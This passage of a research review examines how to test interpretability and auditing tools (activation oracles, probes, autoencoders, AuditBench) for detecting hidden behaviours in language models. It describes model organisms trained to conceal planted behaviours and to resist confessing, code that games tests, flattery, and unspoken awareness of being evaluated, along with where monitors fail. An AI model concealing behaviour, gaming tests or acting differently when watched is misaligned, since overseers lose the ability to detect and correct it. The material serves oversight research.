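Bauer and colleagues released *AObench*, a suite of 11 tests for oracles. Several check for vagueness, invented details or confusion about the subject. Another puts the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. The average score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 with the original training method to 0.310 with the new questions alone and 0.435 with all the changes. The researchers still describe the gain in capability as marginal and say the oracles hallucinate frequently.

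They argue that some earlier failures came from the scoring. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, so accuracy hides useful differences in how strongly they favour "No". On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle had 50% accuracy but an AUC of 0.83. The choice of metric cannot fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC, which was at most about 0.60. Their test used a larger Qwen model and only 20 examples, so the two AUCs may not be comparable.

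Repeated sampling can filter out many false answers. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of the oracle's single answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained, and 94.3% of those were correct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that agreement among 20 answers gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text responses.

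Checking whether an oracle agrees with itself does not help if it makes the same mistake every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle which number the target was about to produce, it kept answering "10" or "12" whatever the sum, so it would agree with itself almost perfectly.

### Blind spots from training

An oracle can also learn to leave out information it has received. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles trained on a model that already concealed a concept became worse at reporting that concept, though they often still reported others. The concept remained detectable inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but did not report it.

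In *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found a similar blind spot in other models. They suggest that an oracle learns to ignore anything present throughout its training data that no training answer refers to. Ignoring it doesn't worsen the training score, so a good score doesn't rule out the blind spot.

Most evaluations avoid this problem because researchers train the oracle on a clean model and then audit altered copies. But a developer may have no clean version if the unwanted behaviour emerged gradually during the target's training.

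### Is restating the input still useful?

Bauer and colleagues briefly tried training a model on the same tasks with the preceding text in place of activations. It performed about as well as an oracle, but they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. They argue that even if it held, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information and help audit different models. But they concede that oracles would then be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

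This defence is reasonable for research. Suppose a user mentions being a doctor at the start of a long conversation. If an oracle recovers this from a single activation much later, a researcher learns that the target still encodes the fact at that point, which the transcript alone does not show. The researcher would still need to rule out a lucky guess, and would not yet know whether the target uses the fact.

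Learning to recover text from activations may also help a verbalizer read more from them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a verbalizer to turn activations into text before training it to answer questions, and finds that this first stage improves the answers.

For an overseer who already has the transcript, a restatement adds little and may introduce errors. Denamganaï tried an oracle on the test of whether a hint had caused the target's answer, and the oracle did no better than the NLAs. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be most valuable for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down. An oracle would have to read that unwritten reasoning directly from the target's state, which is the hardest task for current oracles.

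### Showing that a reader uses the activation

Let X be the full text that the target has processed, W the target's weights, and A the activation. The target computes A from X and W. For a single target W never changes, so the text completely determines the activation, and

I(A; Y | X) = 0

for any fact Y. This is the mutual information between the activation and the fact once the text is known. An activation can still be useful to an overseer who cannot work out what the target would do with the text. But to show directly that a verbalizer reads the target, a researcher should keep the text the same and change the target.

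*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) runs the same text through three versions of a model, each hiding a different secret word, and the natural language autoencoder's verbalizer gives three different answers. If the versions are equally likely, a reader that sees only the text can be right at most a third of the time on average. The activation can supply up to ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats of information about which version produced it.

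Any comparison between an activation reader and a text-only reader should also allow both the same number of attempts. In Li and colleagues' shuffled data, Patchscopes appeared to identify 24% of people's favourite sports and 27% of their favourite board games. A text-only model with as many attempts got 19% of each, so most of the apparent success could have come from repeated guessing.

Secret words may be an easy case, because narrow training can leave an unusually strong signal in the activations. Some of the secret-keeping models Karvonen and colleagues used were trained mostly on ordinary conversations to reduce this problem. Li and colleagues suggest a more natural test, which uses questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently from the same text. If the verbalizer gives the target's answer when it receives the target's activation, and its own answer without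 it, that would be good evidence that it had read the activation.

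## Tests that separate informative tools from uninformative ones

No single test can show that an oversight tool is informative, because each test rules out only some kinds of failure. For example, a tool that only repeats the input text passes any test of whether its output varies, but it has no advantage over a model that reads only the text. The table groups the tests by what a researcher wants to find out.

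| What the researcher wants to know | Typical test | Failures it catches | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output vary? | KL, effective rank, count of dead latents | Constant output, lost dimensions | Random codes, output that varies with something irrelevant |
| Does it depend on this input? | Swap in the output for a different input | Stock answers | Restating the text, reporting the wrong property |
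| Does it depend on what the target has learned? | Random target, partly random tool, model that sees only the text | Structure already in the text, answers from the tool's own knowledge | False details, learned features that have nothing to do with the question |
| Is it true? | Planted truth | False claims, reversed labels, blind spots | Errors about facts unlike the planted ones |
| Does acting on it change the target as predicted? | Edit or delete what the tool found | Information that is present but unused | Changes that any similar edit would cause, rival explanations that predict the same change |

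Tests of variation take the least effort because they need no labels, but an encoder that gives every image a random code can have an almost perfect effective rank. The other tests all need a comparison, and choosing it is most of the difficulty.

### Matched and mismatched outputs

An informative output should fit its own input better than it fits other inputs. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), researchers decoded the activations of the language model DeepSeek V3 while it processed filler text, such as a row of dots. For each example, they produced a list of 50 tokens, which a second language model used to pick an answer. Its first choice was right for 74.6% of 350 examples. When the researchers swapped in the list from another example of the same task, accuracy fell to 0.6%. If the second model could guess the answers without the list, it would probably have kept some of its accuracy.

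The result of a swap test depends on which inputs a researcher swaps. A description of a cooking text will fit that text better than it fits a legal contract, even if every detail in the description is wrong. Swapping descriptions between two cooking texts is a harder test. Neither swap catches a tool that just copies the text, since a copy fits its own input perfectly. Paraphrase tests check for a different problem, which is that a description's wording may carry information in a private code.

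### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave probes a null baseline that researchers still use. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could succeed by using grammatical information in the activations, or just by identifying each word and outputting the label that word usually has.

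To distinguish the two, they built a *control task*. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it fixed, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

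| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the largest can learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar.

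Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model being probed. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making word identity easier to read.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes this method because a control task gives a word like "love" the same label everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task is a pure memorizer, so the task is unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong answer. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task and so looked like the least selective probe, but the paper's other experiments had found the opposite.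 The paper attributes the error to the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. But when a representation makes each word easy to identify, the word's random label is also easy to look up.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that scores a probe by how compactly it lets someone encode the labels, and argues that this needs less tuning. Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will help the model when researchers insert it into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting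 position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

An overseer could do the same for a deception probe. If the training data come from 50 scenarios, the overseer can give each scenario a random label and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe predicts its labels nearly as well as the first predicts deception, the first may only have learned to recognise scenarios.

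### Random targets

Researchers can also replace the object a tool examines, rather than changing the labels as control tasks do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for testing many locations at once.

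The paper recommends running an entire analysis on systems that cannot contain the mechanism of interest. The simplest is the target's architecture with random weights. Others are a copy with only one block randomized, a random rotation of the activations, and a partly trained version of the target, and each one tests a different alternative explanation. Given scores from B such runs, a researcher can compute

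p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 null runs reaches the real score, p is 1/21, or 0.048. The test often takes little compute, since many of the null systems need no training. But according to the paper, passing is a low bar. A tool can score higher on a trained network than on a random one and still describe the trained one wrongly.

### AuditBench

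To check whether a tool's reports are true, researchers need cases where they know the answer, so they often build *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known property. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of these in *AuditBench*, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation, or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

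The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or those examples plus penalties for confessing. These combinations produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The comparison agent could only chat with the model, but it also had ten guesses, so lucky guesses should help both agents.

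| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three methods without the helper model | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
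| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

None of the three best tools uses the model's activations. The five tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On the models with the stronger training, average success was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than without them. On the hardest models, which combined the stronger training with demonstrations of the behaviour, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

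Sheshadri and colleagues describe a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool finds relevant evidence but the agent does not benefit. In one case, a model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. SAE latents for the input and output formats of programming contests were active, which was a good clue, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. With honesty steering, models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agents wasted time on false leads. A low score can therefore mean that the tool's output was uninformative, that it was misleading, or that the agent used it badly.

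The most encouraging result for SAEs came from a model that opposed AI regulation, where success rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8. However, the researchers had tuned their tools on that model and 11 others. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on the same model, and two of the methods with a helper model succeeded in 15. All 12 tuning models had the milder training against confession, which may partly explain why the activation-based tools did better on models with that training.

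Tests that plant a behaviour in a model also need to check that the model shows it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter standard for 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. Each had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model. Seven of the 13 passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the behaviour may be too weak to find.

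### The same behaviour planted in different ways

AuditBench's models differ both in how they were trained and in how strongly they show their behaviours, so it cannot fully separate the effects of the two. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) kept the strength of each behaviour roughly constant. They trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

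The tools' success still varied widely. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time across all the trained models. They identified it only 10.8% of the time when the researchers introduced it during one model's original training, by rewriting part of the preference data, instead of adding it afterwards.

They also made 96 "student" models, each by training a fresh model on the answers of a "teacher" that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests on students whose teachers had learned it through training. The figure was 28.9% when the teacher had learned from demonstrations and 5.6% when it had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. One possible reason is that the original training data have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the teacher but not in a student trained only on the teacher's ordinary answers.

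No training method was consistently the easiest or hardest to audit across quirks and base models. Shuffling the training data made little difference for the one quirk the researchers checked, so random variation between training runs probably does not explain the results. The models had only about a billion parameters each, and larger ones might behave differently. Still, a developer who tests a tool on models made with only one training method could easily get a success rate several times too high. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on models made with several methods, including students, and reporting how often each model shows its behaviour.

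### A planted signal of evaluation awareness

Unlike a secret word, many facts an overseer cares about change from one prompt to the next. One is whether the target thinks it is being tested. Developers usually look for statements about this in the model's written reasoning, but this method can mislead them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but it spontaneously mentioned them less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

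Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign provides a label for each prompt. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model wrote the sign in 5.0% of answers, and in 94.3% when the system prompt said this was an evaluation. When the system prompt said it was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset reported.

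The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They built all the tools on the original model, so no tool had learned what the sign meant. On activations from just before the model began its reasoning, the best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four datasets. The best of 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into likely words, reached 0.717. The best activation oracle readout reached 0.632, while the best readout from the same model without oracle training reached 0.580. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the labels to pick the best version of each tool.

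A text-only baseline also matters, because a tool could score highly just by detecting a word in the prompt. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, each prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. No tool did as well just before the reasoning began.

The poor results may be partly due to the label. The sign was more common on prompts where the original model had written that the text looked like a test question (a correlation of 0.42), but slightly less common where it had written about someone's intention to test it (−0.09). In tasks with tools, the new model rarely wrote the sign even when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. The sign therefore seems to be a better indicator of exam-like prompts than of suspicion of being tested, so a working probe for suspicion could still fail to predict it.

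### Acting on what the tool reports

If a tool has found something the target uses, changing it should change what the target does. But changing any part of a network can affect its output, so an intervention needs a null baseline too.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* tests SAEs on a small network trained to forecast a measure of expected price swings in a fund that tracks the US stock market. The standard analysis found five groups of concepts that reappeared across training runs. The researchers then altered each group's latents and compared the effects with those of altering randomly chosen latents. Only one group passed this test, with an effect 4.49 times the random baseline. It tracked how an option's agreed price compares with the current market price. Probes could still read several of the other concepts from the SAE's code, so the code contained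 information that the network apparently did not use in its forecasts.

Even a random baseline can be too easy to beat. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the parts of five language models that matter for each of six tasks. For most tasks, disabling those parts reduced accuracy more than disabling a random set of the same size and makeup. But disabling the parts identified for the other tasks did almost as much damage. The difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding the parts and 5.4 with another, because different tasks shared many parts. Someone who deletes a supposed deception latent should therefore also try deleting latents for unrelated concepts that are about as important to the model.

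A tool can also pass an intervention test while being a poor detector. Donnelly and colleagues computed a direction as the average difference between activations from prompts that describe an evaluation and prompts that describe real use. Pushing activations along this direction raised the rate of section signs on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 0.2%. But the same direction predicted the sign with a median AUC of only 0.485, no better than chance. A direction can control a behaviour even if the model's activations don't normally vary along it when the behaviour changes.

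### How many cases a comparison needs

Small samples can make any of these comparisons useless. In an invented example, a tool answers 62% of 200 cases correctly, while a baseline with no access to the activations answers 58% of another 200. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.58 × 0.42/200) = 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. The observed difference of 4 points is smaller than its own standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +14. The result is compatible with a useful tool, a useless one and a somewhat harmful one.

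If the tool really were 4 points better, a test of this size would reach statistical significance only about 13% of the time. To reach it 80% of the time at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.04² ≈ 2,350

cases for the tool and as many for the baseline.

Testing the tool and the baseline on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, because those where both are right or both are wrong no longer add noise. If only the tool is right on 12% of cases and only the baseline is right on 8%, about 980 shared cases are enough to detect the difference.

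Repeated runs are a poor substitute for new cases. AuditBench has 56 × 16 = 896 runs per tool, but these cover only 14 behaviours. If a tool happens to work well on two of them, more runs on the same models will not show whether it would work well on a new behaviour.

### When a diagnostic becomes a training target

A diagnostic stops being independent evidence about a tool once developers use it to build that tool. Even using it only to choose between versions can inflate the chosen version's score. Suppose a team makes 20 versions of a tool, all with a true accuracy of 58%, and tests each on 200 cases. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 64.5% on average. Testing the chosen version on new cases removes this bias.

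Testing on new cases doesn't help if training has produced a way to pass the test without the property the test was meant to measure. Das and Chaudhari, for instance, adjusted partly collapsed embeddings so that they passed a test for an isotropic Gaussian.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured a natural language autoencoder by how often its descriptions named a model's secret word, then deliberately trained on that diagnostic by rewarding the verbalizer for naming the word. They trained it on models covering six secret words and ran the final test on models covering seven others. On the Qwen2.5-7B test models, the share of descriptions containing the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%.

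By then this figure alone could no longer show that the descriptions were more informative, because the verbalizer might simply have learned to mention more objects. The researchers therefore counted how often it named the other models' secret words. The rates stayed mostly below 2%, which is good evidence that the verbalizer had become better at reading the secret word.

But the descriptions became less useful in another way. Words that suggest concealment, such as "hint" and "secret", appeared 9 percentage points less often on average and 56 points less often at the worst-affected position in the prompt. An overseer who wants to know whether a model is hiding anything might prefer the verbalizer with the lower score. Training does not always cause this loss, as these words became more common when the researchers trained a verbalizer for Gemma-3-12B, although its success at naming the secret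 word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Developers can guard against such losses by setting aside some tests that they don't use to train the tool or to choose between versions.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Success on planted facts may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from language models, mostly in response to real user prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's misleading input names had caused most of these errors. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

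The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into a test. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would substantially alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours.

None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar for a second target model and for agents based on other language models. Because there were so many claims, and they were the same for every agent, a large benefit would probably have shown up.

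Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier because narrow training leaves something out of place in the activations. To find a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active even though nothing in the conversation mentions it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the conversation, and the auditor has to work out which part matters. The tools often described both the cause and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the claims where the change had an effect.

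These tools can be defended as a way to suggest explanations for people to test. The researchers checked this with four discoveries that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made using natural language autoencoders, including the faulty training data that led Claude to answer in the wrong language. They gave older Claude models a description of each behaviour, without any activations, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Whoever wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, a discovery is better evidence of a tool's value if a model without the tool would not have suggested it.

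The negative result is limited because every behaviour in the test had a cause that someone could isolate by editing the prompt, and anyone able to do that does not need the tool. The agents also could not change the target's activations, because that would have come too close to running the experiment. There may be no clean edit that isolates a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, so neither this test nor a planted section sign can show how well a tool would detect it in an ordinary model.
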